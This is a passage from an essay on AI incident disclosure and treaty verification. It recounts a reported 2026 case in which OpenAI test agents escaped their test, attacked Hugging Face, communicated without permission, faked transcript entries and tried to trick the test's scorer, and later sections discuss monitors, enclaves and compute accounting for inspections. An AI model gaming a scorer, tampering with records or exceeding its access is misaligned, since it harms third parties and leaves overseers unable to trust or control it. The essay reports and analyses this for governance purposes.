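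The AI Office could make that connection by comparing the incident report with the test records. European citizens would depend on the Commission to tell them about it. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the law, and a lawsuit would probably make public much of what happened. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so a large developer would have more to fear from the publicity.

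A foreign government is at a disadvantage under both laws, even if its own hospitals use the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the Commission about security incidents in 2026 before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, but other governments can't rely on companies to do the same. An international agreement on AI would need to give its members a right to be warned promptly. A warning can identify the model and the danger without describing how the developer trained the model.

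### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* explains that developers worry regulators' demands will expose their methods and datasets. A competitor that learns which training method worked can avoid months of failed experiments. Trade secret law offers little help once officials publish the information, because it protects only what is still secret.

The security argument is stronger, because disclosure could harm people outside the company. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help someone repeat it, and a description of a safeguard may show how to get around it. Confidentiality may also make incident reports more candid, because an engineer is more likely to admit uncertainty about what went wrong if competitors and lawyers won't read the report.

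Critics reply that companies can use the same arguments to hide failures. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies. They can often obstruct access just by asserting that something is confidential, it says, while regulators must meet a strict test of necessity before disclosing it. This misreads the test, which limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. The complaint about unsupported confidentiality claims was fair in 2025, but the July regulation now lets the Commission demand a justification for each claim. It is not yet clear how often the Commission will use this power against a company with many more lawyers than the AI Office.

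The critics have a better case against California's rules, because the company decides what to redact and readers have only its own description of what is missing. It might remove a failed test result as a security risk, sometimes rightly, since attackers could learn from it where the model is weak. But the company could still say that the model failed, what kind of danger the test concerned, and whether it released the model anyway. Those facts are much less useful to an attacker than the test itself, and they are what a customer or another government most needs to know.

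## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who disclosed what, and when

In July 2026, shortly before the European Commission could enforce its rules on AI models, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs an online repository for AI models and datasets. An agent is a program built on an AI model that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. No treaty inspectors had a right to investigate, so the public learned what had happened from the two companies and from outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in.

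### From the attack to the reports

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and access credentials, and that it was still checking whether customer data was affected. It had told law enforcement but did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack.

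OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led it to files containing Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face, which was investigating the same incident, had already done so.

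| Date | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, to the public | An AI agent system of unknown origin had attacked it |
| 20 July | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI, to the public | Its models had carried out the attack during a test |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | Related agent activity had begun in May |
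| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research | Full reports |

OpenAI first stated publicly that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the alert on 19 July, but the August report describes much earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test that later led to the attack, and advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had compromised an internal system. They took it offline, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

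OpenAI told the public within a day of recognising its agents' role, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw some of the behaviour. A legal deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, might not have led to earlier disclosure, because nobody had yet understood what the early signs meant. An international agreement could require developers to report such signs confidentially to a secretariat, before anyone knows whether they amount to a serious incident.

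The Australian Medicare case, which concerned the country's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come out. The access took place on 18 June and OpenAI was aware of it in August, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI found out. A hearing followed on 6 October. Hugging Face, by contrast, was informed on the day OpenAI made the connection. Google confirmed an incident from May only after a newspaper reported it.

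Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI identified its agents, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Google also spoke after someone else had. Three cases don't prove much, but they suggest that developers disclose fastest when an outsider already knows. Evidence from companies and governments that detect an intrusion could therefore be as important to an AI agreement as the developers' own reports, and those companies and governments should have somewhere to send it.

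### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

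The researchers had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, then added many more after METR noted in its second draft that the set was incomplete. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

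METR checked whether OpenAI had given it nearly all the relevant transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, it estimated that it had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but to hide an agent it would have had to remove that agent from both. The IAEA had used a similar cross-check when it compared North Korea's plutonium with its waste.

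The agents may have damaged the evidence. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked, although every case it noticed was a small and obvious experiment. METR thought the agents probably had not altered the message records, but could not rule this out. OpenAI collected those records on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive access to its systems.

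The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. METR found several errors in the model's work and worried that its summaries were too charitable to the agents. METR also could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Using a competitor's model might have reduced this risk, but could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to the competitor. Hugging Face had avoided a similar problem by running a model with public weights on its own computers to analyse its logs. Investigators could do the same inside a developer's offices, though the public model might be less capable.

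### What they could not investigate

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of what an independent investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether an incident's causes lay in a model's training and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI added, but not these two. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked.

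The agreed period ended on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped. Agents then compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, and the public has only OpenAI's account of those later compromises. METR also could not test the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. According to METR, OpenAI explained that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish the basic facts sooner. This is a good defence of the August report if a broader inquiry follows, but it would not justify letting a developer permanently exclude the question of why its models behaved as they did.

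OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the group's own web version, includes the same statement. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets so that readers could tell them from the agents' own words.

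The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admitted considering whether their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this helps readers judge the report but does not remove the pressure. A developer that declines to invite METR back has broken no agreement, whereas North Korea had when it shut out the IAEA.

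### Where the accounts differ

The companies and the investigators disagreed most clearly about what the agents were trying to do. On 21 July OpenAI said that "all evidence" suggested the agents were focused on finding a solution to the test, and that they had attacked Hugging Face to get answers. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in late July. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

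METR's figures make the disagreement look smaller. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and counted 97 that were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so many had both motives. About 60% seemed to care most about the scorer and about 30% about the solutions or records, but METR had not checked these classifications closely. OpenAI's mistake was to claim, a day after it had identified its agents, that all the evidence pointed one way. Its statement now links to the August findings at the top but still contains the original sentence.

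OpenAI also disclosed more over time about who else the incident had affected. Its first statement mentioned no other company whose accounts the agents had used. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Its August report names one of these services, Modal, and quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform was not compromised. The report calls another "Organization 1" and says that the activity there did not go beyond one user's account. Withholding the name may protect the service from unfair suspicion, as UNMOVIC tried to protect Iraq's suppliers, but it also prevents outsiders from asking the service whether it agrees with OpenAI's description.

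Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions it had given the agents. It was also less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included code and records from its systems. The 91-page report from METR and Redwood summarizes the missing instructions. According to that report, OpenAI told the agents to solve each task only by the intended method and warned them that other methods would fail. Readers can therefore see that the agents were not following orders when they attacked Hugging Face, but cannot judge whether the exact wording encouraged them to cheat.

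METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR's and OpenAI's reports came out on the same day but mostly covered different matters, so they do little to confirm each other. Hugging Face's records are a better check on OpenAI's account of the attack, because Hugging Face collected them before it knew who was responsible.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR has worked under different terms with other companies, and with Anthropic the terms changed within weeks.

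| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May | Internal models and non-public evidence | Could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| OpenAI incident, August | Messages, transcripts and staff | Could redact non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact anything or block publication |
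| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether it mattered |

The terms for May come from Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's description. Anthropic had the greatest formal power over its review, the October one, because it could have kept the review's existence secret, but it did not use that power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their methods, not their conclusions.

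In November Anthropic had less power to redact evidence but used it much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The public learned the estimated size of the change and how uncertain it was, but much less about its causes.

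Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. The second reason resembles the case for withholding a weapon design. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and only someone who has read the unredacted evidence can judge which reason applies to a given passage.

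The redactions did more damage because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to piece it together. Other experts might have reached a different judgement, so outsiders have less reason to rely on one based on unpublished evidence like this than on the Salisbury laboratory results. Anthropic could partly answer this objection by letting a second group read the same material and publish only whether it agreed.

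METR's access still gave the public an independent check on Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the private and public versions, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider who can compare a public summary with the full text can therefore warn readers that the summary is misleading without revealing what it leaves out. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA routinely asks anyone outside its membership to do this.

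### Who would learn of the next incident

Test results can warn the public before anything goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes results that name the models it has tested. OpenAI's statement of 21 July reproduced an institute chart comparing models on long cybersecurity exercises, and cited the institute's evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex operations. Such scores show what a model can do without explaining how to do it. The public still needs incident reports to learn whether agents have escaped inside a company. METR cites an incident report that the institute published on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests.

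Outside evaluators working permanently inside a developer might notice such incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators as part of its chief executive's call to slow AI progress. McCandlish said METR's November assessment was separate from this commitment, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms from theirs. Embedded evaluators could have made a difference at OpenAI in June, when staff saw a warning sign and let the test continue, but the evaluators would have needed access to security alerts as well as the models.

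The evaluators would learn of a problem early, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators could speak about it. At a minimum, they should be free to say when they disagree with the company and when a redaction affects their conclusions, as METR could in November. They should also be able to take the unredacted evidence to a regulator without the company's permission. Without that right, a developer could admit evaluators, ignore their warnings and still cite their presence as evidence of safety.

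The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could let one government warn the other quickly and privately, which might prevent an escaped agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the Australian government waited much longer for news of the Medicare case. A warning between the two governments would presumably stay confidential unless both agreed to publish it, and companies in other countries would have no right to see it, even if the same agents might attack them.

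## Checking an AI treaty without exposing models

METR's researchers read OpenAI's records at OpenAI's offices, then needed the company's permission to quote them. Inspectors under an AI treaty might work for a rival government, and few developers would give them that much access. Researchers have therefore proposed checks in which a computer examines the secret material and inspectors see only an agreed result, such as whether a training run stayed under a limit. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s and have struggled to build a device that both sides trust.

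### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia have mostly relied on counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads. If an agreement also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need to tell real warheads from fakes. They could do this by measuring radiation, but the measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium in the weapon.

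An information barrier would reduce the measurement to a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes two approaches. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. Templates are harder to fool and can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but the device must store a measurement that reveals the design.

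The country that owns a warhead and the inspectors checking it both have to trust the same measuring device. The owner needs to know that the device can't leak the measurement, and the inspectors need to know that a green light means the warhead is real. The owner usually keeps the device between inspections, so the inspectors have reason to worry about tampering. If the inspectors took it home instead, the owner would worry about what they might find inside. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after almost thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides.

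Their own prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern one has billions, so experts can examine the whole circuit. The engineers who designed it in the 1970s could hardly have hidden a switch to defeat a treaty device that nobody had yet thought of. The prototype sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, M, with the template's count, T:

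χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

A small total means the two objects match, and the two sides would negotiate how small it has to be. In tests with ordinary laboratory sources, the prototype detected subtle differences in two to three minutes. The old processor removes one reason for suspicion, but the device still stores a secret template, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had altered the machine they were using. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes another attempt at simplicity, an analog information barrier for a system that looks for high explosives.

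### A comparison that records no secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid making the secret measurement at all. They borrowed cryptography's zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They published a later version of their proposal in *Nature* in 2014, and Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea behind it with marbles. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, N, and wants to prove that they match without telling Bob the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 − N marbles. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both buckets.

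If both buckets hold 100 each time they repeat the game, the cups almost certainly match. If Alice had filled the buckets unequally to hide a difference, Bob's choice would expose her half the time, so her chance of going undetected for ten rounds would be about one in a thousand. Bob never learns N, because he doesn't see how many marbles were in the buckets at the start.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

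1. The owner and the inspector agree on the total that each neutron detector would count with nothing in front of it.
2. The owner privately preloads each detector with that total minus the count expected through a genuine warhead.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the inspected object.
4. Neutrons pass through both objects, and the detectors add the new counts to the preloads.
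5. The inspector checks that every detector shows roughly the agreed total.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 and a genuine warhead lets 500 neutrons reach one of the detectors. The owner preloads that detector with 700, so a genuine warhead brings it to 1,200. A fake that let 650 through would bring it to 1,350, which is 150 too many, when normal random variation is only about 35 (the square root of 1,200). When the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,200 on every detector and learns neither the 500 nor the 700. The random variation reveals nothing either, because it is the same as it would be with no object there.

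Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with cubes of aluminium and steel in place of weapon parts. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. They measured one pattern that matched the reference and four that did not, ten times each, and could confirm the match and detect significant differences.

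They also calculated how often a cheating owner might succeed. With ten objects, the inspector's random choice would fail to expose the owner one time in ten. If a mismatched pair also had a 10% chance of passing the test, the owner's overall chance of going undetected would be at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the test would reduce this chance.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that a set of identical objects could all be empty containers, so the inspectors need at least one warhead they already know is genuine. They might take it from a deployed missile, but they would have to keep track of it between inspections.

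The proposal also protects secrets only when the test succeeds. If an object doesn't match, the detectors no longer all show the same total, and the pattern reveals part of the preload and so part of the design. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that this was a "nice twist" because it discourages cheating. But Marleau and colleagues warn that an honest owner could also lose secrets if someone misaligned the object. A treaty body could therefore publish the data from a successful test but not from a failed one, even though it would need the failed test's data to support an accusation.

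Marleau and colleagues raise another problem for public findings, which is that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part. An inspector could show someone else a record of the exchange, but that person couldn't rule out that the inspector and the owner of the inspected item had invented it together. In arms control, other governments would want to know that the two weren't colluding, and the proof can't establish this.

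### What an AI inspector needs to know

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), AI inspectors must check both that a developer has described its large computing projects truthfully and that it has no undeclared ones. For most rules, the first check means identifying the models, data and code the developer used so that someone can test them, but these are also what a developer most wants to protect.

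| What inspectors need to establish | Evidence they could use | Secrets close to that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer has declared all its large sites | Chip counts, purchase records and electricity supply | Total computing capacity, suppliers and plans for expansion |
| What the chips at a declared site did | Activity logs, saved copies of models and network traffic | Weights, training code and the identity and requests of customers |
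| How much computation one training run used | The number of chips, their running time and how busy they were | The model's size and the efficiency of the training method |
| Whether a model passed a required test | The model and its answers | Weights, and the inspectors' own test questions |

The inspectors' questions need to be kept secret because a test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge. A developer who knew the questions could also prepare the model for them without making it safer.

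### Running approved code in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program on private data and release only the result. The inspectors and the developer first read and agree on the test program. The developer then supplies the model and the inspectors supply their questions, and neither side sees the other's input. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the inspectors need proof that the enclave tested the same model the developer had trained or released.

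Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and a nonprofit called OpenMined have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Recent Nvidia chips already support the technology, known as confidential computing. Harack argues that code has an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see, because both sides can check that a program keeps and sends only what the job requires.

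Harack thinks regulators could use the method at scale today, but only for material of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. Companies designed confidential computing for business customers, and he would not rely on it to withstand an attack by the United States or China. Treating the most capable commercial models as medium sensitivity seems optimistic, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal their weights.

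The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work, reached a similar view of the hardware in a 2026 update, *Summary*. The update adds that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An enclave can confirm that the intended program tested the intended model, but not that the program measured the right danger.

Manufacturers could build stronger protection into new chips, but that again raises the problem of trusting the device. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of an advanced chip, and that the techniques that might do so would destroy it. New features might also require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and would take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips. Philippe and d'Errico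 (2020) warn more generally in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that attackers can alter hardware below the level of a single transistor. Inspectors of AI chips can't avoid this problem by using a computer as simple as an Apple IIe, because it can't run a modern AI model.

### Re-running samples in a sealed facility

Inspectors could repeat only a small part of a month's work by thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues propose that hardware at the developer's site produce cryptographic commitments as the work proceeds. A commitment is a short string calculated from data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match them if someone changed them later. A developer therefore couldn't fabricate records after learning what the inspectors wanted to check.

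Harack and colleagues combine this with a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart suggest using such a place to re-run parts of the declared work. Put together, the two proposals would work like this:

1. The developer gives the inspectors a commitment for each stage of its work.
2. The inspectors pick some stages at random.
3. The developer sends the code and data for those stages to the neutral data centre.
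4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, repeat the work and compare the results.
5. The inspectors learn only whether each stage passed.

Two runs of the same AI computation can produce slightly different results, so engineers would have to prevent these differences or the parties would have to agree on how much to allow. Building a data centre that all parties trust is a bigger obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues still list a plan for a realistic neutral data centre among their research priorities. Even if governments built one, it would regularly hold several countries' most valuable models, making it an obvious target for spies.

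### Monitors outside the chips and inspectors on site

Other proposals put the monitoring equipment next to the AI chips. A network tap would copy the data that chips exchange, and a secure computer would compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure electricity use to estimate roughly how much computation a site performed. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that such estimates may be precise enough to detect only large violations.

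Harack and colleagues believe engineers could perhaps design, build and install such devices within several months. The devices would do one simple job, so the parties could make them together with older manufacturing methods that both understand. Kütt and Glaser chose an old processor for similar reasons.

Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They say the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips. They also say a determined state could probably get around both the taps and chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Several months looks like a best case, since Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and difficulty of large-scale network monitoring are still unclear.

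In-person inspection needs much less preparation. According to MIRI, inspectors with access to data centres could almost immediately start counting chips, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit developers to interview staff, audit documents and perhaps review code. Managed access could keep them away from unrelated equipment, as it does in chemical plants. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside advanced military hardware, so that inspecting the facilities doesn't expose the hardware.

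Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right about counting chips, but inspectors would seem to need the logs or code to establish what the chips computed last month. Relying more on that access would show them more of what the developer wants to keep secret.

| Method | What exists now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and interviews | Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and question staff | Evidence of how well interviews work against a determined state |
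| Secure enclaves | Commercial versions in recent AI chips, and a demonstration with a developer | Protection against powerful states |
| Re-running samples | Cryptographic commitments | A neutral data centre, and a way to handle small differences in results |
| Network and power monitoring | Ordinary networking equipment and power meters | Devices that both sides trust, and reliable ways to interpret the readings |
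| Tests of a model's abilities | Early methods of evaluation | Tests that reliably measure the danger |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Thirty years of work on information barriers are a reason to doubt such forecasts. However, warhead detectors have almost no customers, while banks and hospitals also want computers that can prove they have kept data private, so companies have a reason to pay for some of the research.

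### One training run over the limit

Suppose a treaty limits any single training run to 10^25 FLOP. A declared site has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and it operates for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. At full speed it would perform:

20,000 × 10^15 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If their utilisation, the share of their full speed they achieve, is 30% to 50%, the site performs about 1.6 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

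The limit applies to a single run, so the site would have stayed within it if it had trained three models with 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP each and spent the rest of its time answering customers' questions. A power meter could give much the same monthly total whether the site had done this or trained one very large model. In either case, a newspaper could easily report that the site had exceeded the limit by as much as 160%.

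Inspectors could clear the site using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the developer shows what its chips were doing until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. The site has 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million of them at 50% utilisation. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 8.9 million chip-hours, the remaining 5.5 million are not enough for an illegal run at that site. Inspectors should assume the highest plausible utilisation. If they assumed 30%, they would calculate that the same run needs 9.3 million chip-hours, and they might clear a site that had enough unexplained hours for a run at 50%.

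Checking random samples could make this manageable. A run of 10^25 FLOP would account for at least 39% of the site's work. If all the records for that run were false, a random sample of ten equal stages of that work would include at least one false record more than 99% of the time. If only 1% of the work were falsely recorded, it would take about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a false record.

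To prove a violation, inspectors need evidence that connects the work to one model. Suppose the logs show that 15,000 chips worked on one job for 24 days at 35% to 45% utilisation. That comes to between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so even the low estimate is over the limit. The commitments show that each saved copy of the model developed from the one before, so this was a single run. The inspectors re-run a sample of stages, and the results match the logs.

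Inspectors can also estimate the training compute from the model itself. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter, or learned number, for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This falls within the range from the logs, so the inspectors have two fairly independent reasons to believe the run broke the limit. If the logs had given a range of 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, they should have reported the evidence as inconclusive.

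The treaty body could then publish:

- the developer's name and the month of the training run
- the limit and the estimated range of 1.1 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- the methods the inspectors used, the number of stages they re-ran and how many matched
- the developer's reply

These facts would not help anyone copy the model. The total computation does not reveal the model's size, because a model half as large trained on twice as much text would need the same amount. The weights, training data, code and customer records could stay secret. The number of chips and their utilisation are more sensitive, since a competitor could use them to judge how efficiently the developer works. The public does not need them to understand the finding.

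If the developer refused to open its logs, the inspectors would have little more than the monthly total. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define such a refusal as a breach in itself. As with North Korea, the treaty body could publish nearly all the evidence for that breach, but it would not have shown that the developer had trained a model over the limit.

### What the confidentiality clauses should settle

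Technical proposals leave many legal questions open. Baker and colleagues, for instance, do not consider which organisation should carry out the checks. The negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide who may see the results, what inspectors may keep and what the public will learn. Earlier treaties suggest several clauses that would avoid known problems.

The treaty should ban inspectors from ever taking model weights away, but confidentiality markings and secrecy agreements like the OPCW's would be adequate for a customer list. The developer should also be able to check everything the inspectors' equipment sends out, as governments can check the material that chemical weapons inspectors take with them.

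States should consent in advance to the publication of a fixed set of facts, like those in the example above, after a finding of noncompliance. An accused state would then have less room to argue over consent, as Iran has with the IAEA, or to choose the least informative version to publish, as many governments did with their aviation audits.

A clause on keeping evidence could use cryptographic commitments. The treaty secretariat would keep only the commitments, and the developer would keep the data for an agreed number of years. If someone later questioned a decision, the developer would have to produce the original data, and the secretariat could check it against the commitments to see whether anyone had changed it.

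The treaty would also have to set the delay between a computation and its inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest that some delay could ease states' security concerns. A training method is presumably worth less to a competitor a year later, but a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in that time. Inspectors could check the amount of computation promptly and ask about training methods later.

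Finally, the text should say what happens after an automatic check fails. Harack and colleagues ask whether people should step in when the system gives an ambiguous result. They almost certainly should, because an honest developer can't work out what to correct from a bare "no". The developer should learn which stage failed and have a chance to repeat the test before other governments hear of the failure. After that, all members should receive the result at the same time, so that nobody gains by leaking it first.

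### Why anyone else should believe the result

A government that did not take part in the inspection may see only a "yes" or "no". It cannot examine the underlying data the way seismologists can examine recordings from nuclear test monitors, so it needs some other reason to trust the result.

Inspectors from rival states could report whether a developer had complied with the treaty. If Chinese inspectors cleared an American developer, few people would suspect them of doing it a favour. An accusation from them would be less convincing, because China might gain from an American company's embarrassment. Rivals could also share an interest in hiding violations from everyone else, the collusion that worried Marleau and colleagues. Adding inspectors from countries without leading AI developers would help with both problems. The UK-Norway Initiative set a precedent in 2007, when it became the first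 effort to involve a state without nuclear weapons in developing an information barrier.

Open designs would let experts in any country look for faults. The UK-Norway project published its software and circuit plans, as did Kütt and Glaser. But a published plan doesn't prove that the machine at the site matches it. Philippe and colleagues would let the inspector choose some detectors for use and take others home to test. An AI treaty could let any member state take home and test monitoring devices from the same batch. The test questions would have to stay secret even if everything else were public.

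The treaty body should also publish how often its checks go wrong. If it runs 1,000 checks a year on honest developers and 1% wrongly indicate a breach, it will get about ten false alarms a year. If one other developer breaks the rules and the check has a 90% chance of catching it, more than nine in ten alarms will still be false. Repeating each failed check with an independent method that has the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to about one every ten years. These figures would help readers understand why two independent failures are much stronger evidence of a breach than one.

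Error rates come from tests under known conditions, so they don't cover a device that someone has secretly altered. They also can't resolve disputes about what the treaty means. Deciding whether two related training jobs count as one run, for example, requires someone to look at the actual records.

A small group of reviewers could check a finding of breach if governments cleared them to read the full file inside the neutral data centre. They would include experts from several states and some who work for no government, and they would publish only whether they agreed with the finding and how confident they were. METR played a similar role when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

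Developers would reasonably object that every extra reader raises the risk of a leak. The treaty body should therefore rely on open designs and error rates for routine checks, and call in reviewers only when it is about to accuse someone or a member disputes a result. It should also publish any reviewer's disagreement, with a technical explanation that leaves out secrets, so that dissent doesn't have to reach the public through a leak, as it did over Douma.
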